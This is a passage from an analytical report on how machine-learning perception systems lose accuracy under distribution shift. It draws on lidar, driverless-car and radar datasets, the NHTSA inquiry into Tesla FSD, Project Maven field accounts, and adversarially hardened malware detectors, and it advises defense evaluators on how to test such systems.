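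$$s^2 \text{ from above, and } s^3 \text{ in three dimensions.}$$

If a detector finds a car but makes every side of the box around it 15% too short, the box passes the overlap test when viewed from above (0.85² = 0.72) but fails it in three dimensions (0.85³ = 0.61).

Wang and colleagues checked whether the detectors were missing cars or misplacing them. They tested the detectors on KITTI and gradually lowered the overlap required between a predicted box and the true one. Below 40%, detectors trained on the other datasets did about as well as the one trained on KITTI, so they were finding the cars but drawing the boxes inaccurately.

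Much of the error was in the size of the bounding boxes. A lidar measures only the side of a car facing it, and the detector estimates the rest from the cars in its training data. The best-selling vehicle was a compact about four meters long in Germany and a pickup truck about five meters long in the United States. The researchers tried several corrections in both directions.

| Average precision in 3D, cars within 30 meters | Trained on KITTI, tested on Waymo | Trained on Waymo, tested on KITTI |
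|---|---|---|
| No correction | 11.9 | 13.1 |
| Average size difference added to each predicted box | 16.2 | 3.9 |
| Retrained on its old scenes with the cars resized | 53.3 | 48.7 |
| Retrained on ten labeled scenes from the new place | 70.9 | 67.0 |
| True size supplied for every car it found | 77.1 | 78.2 |
| Trained on the new place from the start | 85.3 | 82.5 |

Supplying the true car sizes closed 65 points of the 73-point gap between the KITTI detector and the one trained on Waymo's data. A detector in use would not have the true sizes, but average sizes are available from sales or registration records, and resizing the cars in the training data to match the averages closed 41 points. Adding the average size difference to the predicted boxes worked badly because the detectors had already adjusted partway to the new sizes, so the full correction overshot.

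Armies often know the dimensions of enemy vehicles, so a contractor could try the same resizing before anyone has filmed those vehicles in the field. Training on labeled scenes worked even better. On KITTI, detectors from two of the American datasets needed only 20 labeled scenes to match a detector trained from scratch on 500. This is more encouraging than the WILDS results with unlabeled images. However, this shift had one dominant cause, and a shift with many causes might require far more labels.

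The loss was proportionally larger at long range. For German cars within 30 meters, a detector trained on a Californian dataset from the ride-hailing company Lyft achieved 85% of the local detector's bird's-eye-view score. At 50 to 70 meters, it achieved 47%. Evaluators should therefore report accuracy by distance, especially for sensors that must find distant vehicles.

A better sensor can hide accuracy lost to distribution shift, as an easier product category did in the Amazon reviews. The nuScenes dataset, from Boston and Singapore, used a 32-beam lidar, which returns few points from each car. A detector trained on it scored 38.1% on nuScenes itself and 38.2% on the Lyft data, which was collected with a denser lidar. A detector trained on the Lyft data scored 87.3% there, 49 points higher than the nuScenes detector. A ministry could miss a similar loss if it fitted a better camera to a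 system just before deploying it in a new theater.

These datasets differed in lidar model, weather and time of day as well as country, so the raw drops don't isolate the effect of moving from Germany to America. The resizing experiments are better evidence because they changed only the cars in each scene.

### Limiting use to tested conditions

The industry's main answer is to restrict its cars to their operational design domain. This gives any untested domain a weight of zero in the weighted sum of domains. Excluding snow, for example, means the detector doesn't have to work there, though it performs no better in snow than before.

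Limiting use in this way makes the system less available. If the hypothetical clear-and-snow detector worked only in clear weather, its accuracy in the winter campaign would rise from 70.5% to 95%, but it could not be used on the 70% of days with snow. A taxi company would lose fares on those days, but an army would lose its sensor, and an enemy that learned about the restriction could wait for snow.

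Waymo widens its domain in stages, and San Diego went through several in 2026. In July the company was preparing to remove the human supervisors from its cars there and in three other cities (Holt, *Waymo will soon go fully autonomous in four more cities*, 2026). In August it received permission to offer rides there (Campbell, *Waymo receives permission to offer rides in Sacramento and San Diego*, 2026). In September it began admitting people who had signed up, and *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026) put the number of cities with a service at 14. The company opened the San Diego service to everyone on October 14 (Waymo announcement, *From the road*, 2026). Two weeks later San Diego was one of five areas where Waymo was adding nearly 250 square miles in total (Lambert, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*, 2026).

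Waymo treats weather in a similar way. By October 2025 its cars were driving in rain, fog, sandstorms and freezing temperatures, according to the company's *Creating an all-weather Driver* (2025), and it was preparing them for snow. Engineers first collected data in snow ranging from a light dusting to a whiteout. They then developed software that distinguishes snow, slush, ice and normal road, and tested it on public roads, on closed courses and in simulation. The last step is to open the service with rules, based on local conditions, about when cars may operate.

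By then, Waymo had driven tens of thousands of miles in snow, equal to less than 0.1 percent of its more than 100 million driverless miles. The announcement includes no accuracy or crash figures for snow, so outsiders can judge the procedure but not how well it worked.

### What Waymo's crash record covers

By the end of June 2026, Waymo had logged more than 270 million driverless miles in the five metropolitan areas it analyzes. It reports 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths.

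Most of those miles come from three places. Along with its mileage by city through March 2026, Waymo reports 94% fewer serious crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance, or 47 fewer. That implies about 50 such crashes for human drivers and about three for Waymo's cars. The last column below divides the 50 among the cities by mileage, assuming for simplicity that human drivers have serious crashes at the same rate in all of them.

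| Area | Driverless miles (millions) | Share of miles | Serious crashes expected of human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 80.6 | 37% | 18 |
| San Francisco Bay Area | 67.1 | 30% | 15 |
| Los Angeles | 51.8 | 23% | 12 |
| Austin | 15.8 | 7% | 4 |
| Atlanta | 5.4 | 2% | 1 |

Human drivers would have had only about one serious crash in Atlanta over that distance, so even a perfect record there would be little evidence of how well the cars handle the city. The overall figure is strong evidence about Phoenix and San Francisco, but much weaker evidence about the next city. The cars also drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance, according to analysts of the data cited by Quartz (2026).

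A crash rate measures the whole system, including its maps, its sensors and how cautiously it drives. A car might detect pedestrians less reliably in a new city and still avoid crashes by slowing down, so nobody can calculate a perception model's performance gap from these figures. Companies can also choose to open where they expect to do well, which favors good results, whereas WILDS kept only shifts that hurt performance.

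A defense ministry could copy these stages by first allowing a system in one region with an analyst checking every output, then dropping the checks or adding regions as evidence accumulates. But a taxi company can postpone a launch if the evidence is poor, while an army may have to fight in fog or in a region it never planned for.

### Noticing that conditions have changed

Some limits on use are easy to enforce. A car can compare its position with a map, and an operator can keep the fleet parked when the forecast is bad. But glare or a dust cloud can appear within seconds, so the car has to detect it by itself. Engineers may add a safety monitor, which checks for danger while the system is running and triggers a response.

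*Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) explains why perception models are difficult to monitor. A factory robot's monitor can compare the robot's braking distance with the laser-measured distance to the nearest obstacle. A car needs a subtler rule, because it should stop for a pedestrian but only slow slightly for a moving vehicle. A simple laser reading can't tell the two apart, so the monitor would need a perception model, which is the component it is supposed to check.

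Monitors for perception models check the model's input, internal values or output for signs that it may be failing. Much of the research is about flagging out-of-distribution inputs, but Ferreira and colleagues argue that monitors should be judged by whether they catch wrong predictions. Suppose a detector is wrong on 20 of 100 foggy frames and 27 of 900 clear ones. A perfect fog alarm would go off on all 100 foggy frames, including 80 that the detector got right, and would miss 27 of the 47 errors.

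How the system should respond depends on the cause. Software can remove some noise from an image, and a backup sensor can replace a faulty camera. Neither helps if a familiar object looks unusual, like an overturned truck. If the object belongs to none of the model's classes, the model cannot classify it correctly, so the response must not rely on getting a better answer from the model.

When a monitor warns that a sensor is unreliable, a car can slow down, stop or hand control to a driver, and surveillance software can send the doubtful image to an analyst. A missile in its last seconds of flight or an air-defense battery under attack has no equally safe option, so the warning is less useful there. Evaluators should test the monitor together with the response it triggers, within the time the operator would have.

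### Tesla's driver assistance in glare, fog and dust

The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), has been investigating how such a monitor performs in ordinary use in Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD). FSD does most of the driving but requires the driver to watch the road and take over when necessary. In mid-2021, Tesla began switching from cameras and radar to cameras alone. It added degradation detection software, which is supposed to detect when the cameras' view is too poor and warn the driver.

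NHTSA opened the inquiry in October 2024 because of four crash reports. By March 2026 it had identified nine crashes, one fatal (NHTSA, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions*, 2026). In the crashes it reviewed, FSD failed to detect common conditions that impaired its view, or gave no alert until just before impact. Tesla's responses revealed more crashes in similar surroundings, and in each one FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. NHTSA was also checking whether six other incidents were related, according to FOX 13 Seattle's *NHTSA heightens investigation into Tesla's driver-assistance system*, which cites Reuters.

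These findings show that the perception software and its monitor can fail together. If both depend on the same cameras, glare can affect both. A military evaluator should ask whether a monitor has any source of information that the main sensor lacks. The findings don't give a failure rate, because they don't show how often FSD drove safely through glare or fog, or how often it warned the driver in time.

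Tesla began developing a software update on June 28, 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA and seven months after the crash itself. According to Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if it had been installed at the time.

In March 2026 NHTSA upgraded the inquiry to an engineering analysis, a more detailed stage that can lead to a recall. The analysis covers about 3.2 million vehicles (NHTSA, 2026). In July the agency sent Tesla a long list of questions, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). A defense evaluator could put much of the list to a contractor almost unchanged. NHTSA asked for the greatest distances at which FSD can detect and classify objects in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare. It also asked which visibility problems FSD recognizes and drives through, which make it hand over control, and which it can't recognize.

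NHTSA also asks how long FSD takes to recognize a problem after it comes into view, how long it then takes to alert the driver, and how much time passes between the alert and FSD switching itself off. The car keeps moving during each interval. At 30 meters per second, or about 67 miles an hour, it travels 120 meters if the system takes two seconds to recognize dust and the driver takes two more to react.

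The agency also requested everything related to an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us", which it considers relevant to the limits of relying on cameras alone. Waymo uses radar and lidar as well as cameras, but comparing the two companies' records can't show how much the extra sensors help, because Waymo also restricts where its cars drive and FSD has a human driver as its backup.

Tesla asked for more time on eight of the questions, including those about the crashes and the radar document, and NHTSA gave it until September 23 (*Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01*, 2026). Answers to the questions about performance in fog, smoke and glare were still due in August. In early December 2026 the investigation was still open and had not led to a recall.

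### What a fleet supplies and a weapon sensor lacks

A large fleet of driverless cars encounters rare conditions in ordinary driving. Waymo's fleet drove about 50 million driverless miles between the end of March and the end of June 2026. By contrast, the sensor in an anti-ship missile may spend years in storage and then observe an enemy ship only briefly. Firing ranges provide more hours of observation, but mostly of friendly vehicles or mock targets.

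Surveillance sensors are an exception because they may operate every day. A ministry could run a new model silently on their imagery and compare its answers with analysts', as Google did with its mammography system in London. This would test the model on real terrain and weather, though not on how an enemy behaves in wartime.

Fleets also record their failures. A car that doesn't detect a truck may hit it, and investigators will know the truck was there. Even so, Tesla told NHTSA that limitations in its data and labeling had prevented it from identifying relevant crashes uniformly, and the agency believes this may have led to under-reporting. When a military system fails to detect an object, there may be no such evidence. A missile also destroys its own sensor, so its images survive only if it transmits them first. A ministry that wants to count missed detections has to store images in which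 the model detected nothing and pay analysts to search a sample of them.

Carmakers can then retrain the software and send it to the cars. But frequent updates make past evidence harder to interpret. In March 2026 NHTSA still didn't know when Tesla had released an update to address glare or which vehicles had it, and in its July letter the agency asked for the software version in every crash. A good record from one version is only partial evidence about the next, given how much the performance of identically trained tumor detectors varied at a new hospital.

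NHTSA also asked Tesla to explain "regressions", a measure in its internal documents. In software testing, the word usually means cases that a new version handles worse than the old one. A weapons program can look for these even if it updates its model only once a year. Its testers need a fixed set of difficult recordings, kept out of training, to run every new version on before release.

The Tesla inquiry began with reports that manufacturers must file under NHTSA's Standing General Order after certain crashes involving automated driving or driver assistance. The public sees less of these reports than the regulator does. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) reports that in two fatal crashes, Teslas had been stationary in live traffic lanes with driver assistance engaged, and that Tesla redacted the reasons from its reports. In November, *Tesla Autopilot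 or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) raised similar questions about how much the public can learn from redacted federal records.

A defense ministry could order its units to report every known misidentification, along with the software version, the weather and the distance to the target. It would also have to record how much the units used the system, just as NHTSA asked Tesla for monthly mileage in each driving mode. Ten errors in 50 hours of use would be a reason to withdraw a sensor, while ten in 5,000 hours might be acceptable.

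## What published military tests show

Civilian researchers have found that models often lose accuracy in new places, rely on misleading cues and give wrong answers with high confidence. There is little public evidence on whether military models do the same. It consists mainly of a collection of radar images from the 1990s, a simulated drone dataset, and officers' and journalists' accounts of systems in use.

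### When a civilian result carries over

External validity is the degree to which a study's finding holds outside the study. A doctor worries about it when a drug trial enrolled only patients younger than her own. The computer scientists Judea Pearl and Elias Bareinboim formalized the problem mathematically and called it transportability. In the simplest case, an investigator can apply a result to a new setting by estimating how the effect depends on each factor that differs, then reweighting to match the new setting, as with the clear-and-snow detector.

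Say a dashcam detector loses 5 points in light fog and 30 in dense fog, and a civilian study had equal amounts of both, so that it reported an average loss of 17.5 points. In a valley where 90% of the fog is dense, the expected loss is 0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 5 = 27.5 points. (All these numbers are invented.)

The calculation assumes that dense fog lowers the military detector's performance by the same 30 points, and that nothing else relevant differs between the two settings. Both assumptions will usually be false. Radar forms images through cloud and fog, so there is no reason to expect a radar recognizer to lose 30 points in those conditions. Drones also view vehicles from above, unlike dashcams. So evaluators can't predict the size of a military drop from the size of a civilian one alone.

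The pattern can still carry over if its cause is present in both settings. Lidar detectors drew boxes of the wrong size around American cars because they had learned the size of German ones. Any military system that infers a vehicle's hidden dimensions from its training data could make the same mistake, though the error may be much larger or smaller. A system that only identifies the type of vehicle would not make this mistake, because it does not output a box.

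Civilian findings with a demonstrated cause are more useful to a defense evaluator than findings of a large, unexplained drop in performance. For example, nobody has established what changes between wildlife camera locations, so an evaluator can't check whether the same thing changes between Poland and Taiwan.

| Civilian finding | Cause | Where a military program might have the same cause |
|---|---|---|
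| Pneumonia models used signs of which hospital took the X-ray | Disease was more common at one hospital | Each vehicle type appears on its own patch of ground |
| Lidar detectors misjudged the size of cars | Local cars differed from those in training | The enemy drives larger or smaller vehicles |
| Tumor detectors did badly at a new hospital | Hospitals stain slides differently | A new sensor renders the same scene differently |
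| Classifiers stayed confident on unfamiliar subtypes | Training covered few subtypes | New, modified or damaged vehicles |

### MSTAR: the same vehicles from a slightly different angle

The best-known public collection of military radar images is MSTAR (Moving and Stationary Target Acquisition and Recognition), from the Air Force Research Laboratory and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Each small, square image shows one parked vehicle in the middle, such as a tank or an armored carrier, and the model identifies the vehicle type. Because someone has already found and centered the vehicle, the test covers classification but not detection.

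Researchers usually train on images taken at a depression angle of 17 degrees, with the radar beam pointing 17 degrees below the horizontal. They test at 15 degrees under "standard operating conditions". Tests under "extended operating conditions" use images taken at 30 degrees, or a variant or configuration missing from training, such as a tank without its external fuel drums.

Some geometry shows how unequal these tests are. On flat ground, a vehicle of height h casts a radar shadow of length

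$$\frac{h}{\tan\theta},$$

where θ is the depression angle. For a tank 2.2 meters tall, that is 7.2 meters at 17 degrees, 8.2 meters at 15 degrees and 3.8 meters at 30 degrees. The standard test lengthens the shadow by 14%, while the 30-degree test cuts it nearly in half. Xiong, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *LDSF*, a paper on a radar recognizer, note that shadows help with classification. They also describe radar images as sensitive to viewing angle in general, so that two images of one vehicle type can differ greatly while images of different types look alike.

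Deep networks classify nearly all the images correctly under standard conditions and usually do somewhat worse at 30 degrees. The standard score is weak evidence about distribution shift because the training and test images are two degrees apart and largely show the same individual vehicles. The standard test is closer to a hospital's internal test than to an external one. The difference between the two scores doesn't measure the effect of the angle alone, because the usual 30-degree test has four vehicle types and the standard test has ten. Random guessing would therefore score about 25% at 30 degrees and 10% on the standard test.

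MSTAR is also small compared with photograph collections. Xiong and colleagues warn that networks easily overfit such limited radar data, memorizing the training images instead of learning what the vehicles have in common. They tested their recognizer under two protocols they consider more rigorous than the usual ones.

### Does the ground give the vehicle away?

In a 128-by-128-pixel MSTAR image, the vehicle fills a square of roughly 40 by 40 pixels, less than a tenth of the image. The rest is shadow and clutter, the radar term for echoes from grass, soil and trees. If each vehicle stayed in one spot while the radar passed at 17 and then at 15 degrees, the same clutter surrounds it in the training and test images. A network could then learn to recognize the ground along with the tank, much as the X-ray models learned to recognize the hospital.

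Dong, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Background Debiased SAR Target Recognition via Causal Interventional Regularizer*, tested how background affects two standard image networks. They masked all but the central 40, 64, 88 or 128 pixels of each image. Accuracy fell steadily as they left more background in. They also cite a 2019 experiment by Zhou and colleagues, in which replacing the background significantly affected recognition.

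The replacement experiment indicates that networks respond to the background, because replacing it changed their results. The masking experiment shows that the background lowers the score even on MSTAR's own test images. If the background had reliably revealed the vehicle type, it should have raised the score on those images, as the hospital cue did for pneumonia. Dong and colleagues' result is therefore better explained by clutter interfering with recognition than by clutter helping it, although both could happen with different vehicles in the same collection.

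A more direct test would blank out the vehicle and its shadow and train a network to identify the vehicle type from the ground that remains. With ten equally common types, a network that learned nothing from the ground would be right about 10% of the time. A score of 50% would mean that the ground in these images helps identify the vehicle, and that some unknown part of every accuracy published for the collection may come from the ground. A contractor could run this check on its own data in an afternoon, and an evaluator should ask for the result.

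Dong and colleagues propose a remedy based on causal reasoning. They treat the vehicle as the proper cause of the label and the background as interference, then train the network to give more weight to features associated with the vehicle. This improved existing recognizers' scores on MSTAR, but it doesn't show that the network would ignore the ground in a country missing from its training data. Testing that would require images of the same vehicle types on different terrain.

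The MSTAR vehicles were also what radar engineers call cooperative, because nobody was trying to hide them.

### Simulated weather from a drone

MDS-A is a more recent dataset with a more demanding test, though all of its images come from a simulator. *Multiple Distribution Shift* (Ngu, Taparia and colleagues, 2025) introduces the dataset. The team included researchers from the Department of Defense and West Point, and DARPA and the Army funded the work. They flew a virtual drone over a virtual city, took pictures looking straight down, and labeled pedestrians, vehicles, vegetation and construction.

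The researchers made six training sets of 1,000 images each. One set had clear weather. In each of the other five, one effect (rain, snow, fog, dust or falling maple leaves) was strong and the rest were weak. They trained a separate detector on each set and tested it first on 100 new images in the same weather, then on three sets of 1,000 images in which several effects could be strong at once. The table gives F1 scores.

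| Detector trained in | Same weather | Mixed set 1 | Mixed set 2 | Mixed set 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0.68 | 0.31 | 0.15 | 0.41 |
| Snow | 0.72 | 0.57 | 0.32 | 0.57 |
| Dust | 0.70 | 0.57 | 0.32 | 0.52 |
| Maple leaves | 0.73 | 0.57 | 0.32 | 0.57 |
| Rain | 0.70 | 0.57 | 0.32 | 0.52 |
| Fog | 0.67 | 0.55 | 0.31 | 0.48 |

Every detector did worse in mixed weather, but as with the wheat images, some of the drop may be because the mixed-weather images are harder. Ngu and colleagues did not train a detector on mixed-weather images to find out how much.

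Comparisons within a column are safer because every detector in it was tested on the same images. On the first mixed set, the clear-weather detector scored 0.26 below most of the others, a gap that only the training data can explain. That gap accounts for about two-thirds of the detector's fall from 0.68 to 0.31. On the second set, the training data accounts for 0.17 of a fall of 0.53. The rest could come from the images being hard or from the weather detectors also lacking relevant training.

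Detectors trained on different kinds of bad weather performed surprisingly alike. The maple-leaf detector did as well as the snow detector on all three sets. One likely reason is that each weather set contained weak versions of the other effects, so five of the detectors trained on a little of everything, while the clear-weather detector trained on none of it. If so, a developer who can't collect a thousand images of every kind of weather might gain a lot from a few of each. But the experiment was not designed to test this explanation, and with a single detector per training set, differences of a few hundredths could be due to chance.

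Ngu and colleagues also added a filter that learns rules for spotting probable mistakes, such as a pedestrian overlapping a vehicle, and discards those detections. On the second mixed set, it raised the clear-weather detector's precision from 0.16 to 0.54, while recall fell from 0.14 to 0.13. The operator would see far fewer false alarms, but the system would still miss 87% of the objects. The filter changed nothing for the maple-leaf, rain and fog detectors.

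Weather certainly hides or alters objects in war too, but the size of the effect measured here should not be assumed for military systems. Ngu and colleagues included no military vehicles and did not compare simulated fog with real fog. They also scored all four categories together, so the figures for vehicles alone could be much better or worse.

### The Air Force recognizer

The experimental Air Force program that was right about 25% of the time was using a new sensor, viewing from a new angle, and looking for several missiles instead of one. MSTAR results make it plausible that the change in angle alone caused much of the drop in accuracy, at least if the sensor was a radar, but Maj. Gen. Simpson did not say what kind of sensor it was.

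The change in the number of missiles may have affected the scoring as well as the task. When a scene contains several missiles, the program can find some and miss others, so the score depends on how the testers count. If they counted each missile separately, a program that found exactly one of four missiles in every scene would score 25%, even if it were no worse than before at finding a single missile.

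To separate the causes, the testers could have changed one condition at a time from the original setup, which takes three more tests. Testing all combinations takes eight tests in total and would also show whether the changes make each other worse, as time and region did in the WILDS satellite images. If nearly all of the loss came from the overhead angle, the Air Force would need overhead training images. If it came from the new sensor, training on more angles from the old sensor wouldn't help much.

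In *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, Missy Cummings, a researcher and former Navy aviator, says that recognizers become brittle when too much of their training data comes from one vantage point. This agrees with the civilian evidence on variety in training data, but Simpson's example can't confirm it because it doesn't separate the effects of three changes.

### What counts as Maven's accuracy

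Most of the other field accounts concern Project Maven, which the Pentagon began in 2017 to find objects in drone video. The name now covers several things. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, distinguishes the program's target recognition models from the Maven Smart System, a software platform built by Palantir. The platform maps the models' detections alongside intelligence from many other sources, and analysts can use it to confirm or reject the detections. A performance figure for "Maven" could therefore describe a model alone or a model with people correcting it.

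Two accounts of Project Maven's first trials show how much reported performance depends on the metric. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven*, citing Defense One, reports that the software could identify people, vehicles and types of building with about 80% accuracy a week after combat trials began. Special operators in Somalia, where the software was first deployed, found it useless and disconnected it. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of a book on the project, reports that more than half of the early detections were wrong.

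Both could be true if, for example, the software found 80 of the 100 objects in a video and also marked 90 things that weren't there. It would have found 80% of the objects, but 53% of its detections would be wrong. An official describing the program's progress might well quote the 80% figure, while an operator would notice the false detections. In Somalia the software labeled clouds as flying school buses, according to *Point, click, destroy* (2026), The Economist's review of the same book.

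A later comparison of Maven with human analysts is equally hard to interpret. *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, which summarizes a Bloomberg report, states that Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time in tests, compared with 84% for analysts working with the Army's 18th Airborne Corps. It also states that Maven's training data emphasized deserts and that its success rate dropped in other environments. The summary doesn't mention false alarms, the number of objects, or whether the analysts worked on the same images under the same time limit.

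The time limit matters a great deal. Katrina Manson, the Bloomberg reporter who wrote the book, told The Wire China in 2026 that Maven's developers struggled to measure accuracy partly because they had no human baseline. They also objected to comparing software with people, because software can search far more territory and pass what it finds to an analyst for checking. A model that finds 60% of the vehicles in a whole province may be more useful than an analyst who finds 84% of those in one valley, though it may be less useful if it produces too many false detections for the analyst to check.

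In one anecdote, an analyst took 40 seconds to notice a shepherd walking into view just before a drone strike. Maven, tested afterwards on the same video, took less than a second. But this is a single case, chosen because the analyst had been slow, so it doesn't show how often the software would miss a shepherd whom an analyst sees.

### From Afghanistan to the Philippines

Manson's account of models trained on desert footage is the clearest military parallel to the civilian tests in new places. The Economist's review says accuracy fell from 70% in Afghanistan to 30% in the Philippines, where people walked in front of green jungle instead of dusty yellow ground. In her interview with The Wire China, Manson said "30 percent accuracy or lower" but did not mention the 70%, so the 40-point drop depends on the review's figure.

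The green background is a plausible cause of the drop, since civilian models readily rely on background cues. But Manson also says that the objects were different, and jungle may hide people better than desert does. If a model trained in the Philippines from the start would have reached 75% there, the training data caused almost all of the drop, but if it would have reached only 40%, the terrain caused most of it.

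An analyst with the footage could test the background explanation fairly easily by cutting people out of the Philippine video, pasting them onto Afghan ground, and running the model again. The same method exposed the X-ray markers. If accuracy recovered, the background had caused the drop. If it stayed low, the people must have looked different, perhaps because of their clothing or the camera angle.

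### Retraining in Ukraine, and at sea

When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, models that had worked in the desert failed again, with detection scores falling to between 10% and 30%. Manson told The Wire China that they couldn't recognize objects in snow or distinguish intact tanks from tanks whose turrets had been blown off. The second failure meant the software couldn't assess damage, and a commander without that information may fire another missile at a wreck.

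The Americans then collected satellite images of the Russian tanks lined up on the road to Kyiv and had the software companies retrain their models. Developers did this overnight, Manson says in the podcast *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026). The scores began to rise, but she told The Wire China that the recovery took time. Both statements can be true if each round of training took a night and the models needed many rounds.

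This is the best military evidence that labeled images from the new place help, as they did for the satellite and lidar models in civilian research. The lidar detectors needed few labeled scenes, but that finding does not carry over to Ukraine, because their shift had one main cause, while in Ukraine the terrain, the weather, the vehicles and their condition all changed. The Economist reported that training a single Maven algorithm might take 10,000 labeled images.

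Nobody has published the scores after retraining or identified the test images. A column of tanks on an open road is easy to detect, and thousands of pictures of it mostly show the same tanks. A model could improve greatly on that column and still be poor at finding a tank parked under trees.

The number of targets does not measure the system's accuracy. By May 2022 the 18th Airborne Corps was often passing Ukraine the locations of possible targets, and on its busiest day it passed 267. Early on, the system often took eight seconds to load because data crossed the Atlantic as many as four times, Manson explained in Fresh Air's *'Sueño Perro' pulls from the unused scraps of Iñárritu's groundbreaking film* (2026), a radio episode that opens with an interview about her book. The models were later retrained, but faster networks and growing experience would have raised the daily count even with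 the original models.

The Economist's review contains one figure that an evaluator could use directly. Long after its arrival in Ukraine, Maven was still producing ten incorrect detections per square kilometer. At that rate, a search of 100 square kilometers would produce 1,000 false detections. If the area held 20 real vehicles and the software found every one, about 2% of its detections would be correct. A rate per square kilometer also lets a commander estimate how many analysts a search will need, which a percentage alone does not.

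*Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a study based on interviews with the 18th Airborne Corps and its contractors, reports that soldiers in training exercises also noticed an algorithm getting worse as the weather shifted. It still worked, and the soldiers helped the developers improve it across different conditions. The Corps ran its development in 90-day cycles tied to regular exercises, so the people who saw a failure could soon test the repair. Probasco gives no scores, and soldiers can report only the degradation they notice.

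More data has not solved the problem at sea. In 2023 Maven's developers began collecting images of Chinese vessels on a large scale, and they eventually showed the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff a model that could recognize a Chinese destroyer. Manson says accuracy is still lower than anyone would want. Some of the boats carrying the software have only one camera, and a drop of spray on the lens can interrupt tracking. As with the Arizona wheat fields, the remedy may be better hardware, in this case a second lens.

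The 2026 strike on a school in Minab, Iran, is not evidence about perception models, because reports blame outdated intelligence.

### Missing numbers

Almost none of the field accounts answer the basic questions about a measurement.

| Account | Score | Metric | Number of cases | What differed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air Force recognizer | About 25%, earlier score not given | "Accurate", undefined | Not given | Sensor, angle and number of missiles |
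| Maven's first combat trials | About 80% | "Accuracy", undefined | Not given | No second condition |
| Maven and Army analysts | 60% and 84% | Share of objects identified | Not given | Software or people, perhaps also images and time |
| Afghanistan and the Philippines | 70% and 30% | "Success rate", undefined | Not given | Background, objects and perhaps visibility |
| Ukraine before retraining | 10% to 30% | "Detection score", undefined | Not given | Snow, vehicles, damage and perhaps sensor |

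The accounts are also not a fair sample. Journalists hear more about models that collapse in a new country than about models that work as well as before, because failures make better stories. But officials and contractors have an incentive to publicize successes and keep failures classified. Since nobody knows which of these pressures is stronger, the accounts can't show how often military models fail in new places, only that large failures happen, and in conditions where the civilian research would predict them.

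The Philippines account would have been far more useful if it had included a mixed-to-test score, from a model trained partly on Philippine footage, and the accuracy of experienced analysts on the same clips. If the analysts had found only 40% of the people under the trees, for example, a model's score of 30% would seem to reflect the limits of the camera more than a failure of the model.

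## How an adaptive enemy changes the evidence

Most civilian evidence concerns natural shift, a change that nobody made to defeat the model. The jungle in the Philippines and the snow in Ukraine, which lowered Maven's scores, were also natural shifts. An enemy can cause an adversarial shift, a change it chose in order to defeat the model. Evaluators then need a different number from the same tests, and sometimes no test they have run can provide it.

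### From an average to a worst case

Under natural shift, weather and terrain determine q_d, the share of field data that comes from each domain d. A model's expected error is the average of its error rates e_d in those domains, weighted by their shares.

An enemy that can choose the shares will put all the weight on the domain where the model does worst. A weighted average can't exceed its largest term, so the error becomes

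$$R_{\text{chosen}} = \max_q \sum_d q_d e_d = \max_d e_d.$$

If the enemy moves only in snow, the clear-and-snow detector's accuracy falls to its worst-group accuracy, 60%, whatever the forecast.

Real enemies have less freedom than the formula allows, because troops need supplies on clear days too. An enemy might, for example, be able to postpone only half of its clear-weather trips until it snows.

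| Situation | Share clear | Share snow | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test set | 90% | 10% | 91.5% |
| Winter campaign, enemy ignores the detector | 30% | 70% | 70.5% |
| Enemy postpones half of its clear-weather trips | 15% | 85% | 65.3% |
| Enemy moves only in snow | 0% | 100% | 60% |
| Enemy alters its vehicles | any | any | unknown |

In the last row the enemy has created a new domain by painting, covering or rebuilding its vehicles. If U is the set of all appearances it can give them, the worst case is

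$$R_{\text{new}} = \max_{P' \in U} e(P').$$

The scores for clear weather and snow put no limit on this error, because neither test included an altered vehicle. Accuracy might be 55% or 5%. It might even rise, if the enemy guesses wrong and makes its trucks easier to recognize. The evaluator could calculate a range when the untested condition was dust, because dust would affect only 20% of the campaign, but the enemy can paint every truck. To narrow the range, an evaluator has to reason about U itself, which depends on what the enemy knows and what it can afford.

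### Robust to drift, easy to fool

A model can cope well with natural change and still be easy to fool. In *REPLICANT*, McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues (2026) measured both properties in the same seven Android malware detectors. They trained an attack program to modify malware so that a detector accepts it and the malware still works. They then compared five ways of maintaining the detectors over three years.

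| How the developer maintained the detector | F1 over three years | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| No maintenance | 26.7 | 99.9% |
| Monthly retraining on ordinary new apps | 49.8 | 98.2% |
| One-time hardening on disguised malware | 29.5 | 0.1% |
| Hardening, then monthly retraining on ordinary apps | 47.9 | 19.4% |
| Monthly retraining on ordinary and disguised apps | 49.0 | 0.6% |

Monthly retraining nearly doubled the F1 score but barely affected the attacks' success rate. Hardening greatly reduced that rate and had little effect on F1, though ordinary retraining afterwards removed some of the protection. The lowest attack success rates somewhat overstate the hardened detectors' robustness, because the attack program could not adapt to them. Attackers with full access to those detectors succeeded 9.9% of the time.

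Distribution shift can also make a detector easier to attack. A version of the attack that used only a detector's verdicts succeeded 70.0% of the time on malware from the detectors' training period and 95.4% of the time on malware from three years later.

Hardening, which researchers call adversarial training, solves a problem with two nested steps:

$$\min_{\phi}\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{x' \in \Delta(x)} L\big(f_\phi(x'), y\big)\Big]$$

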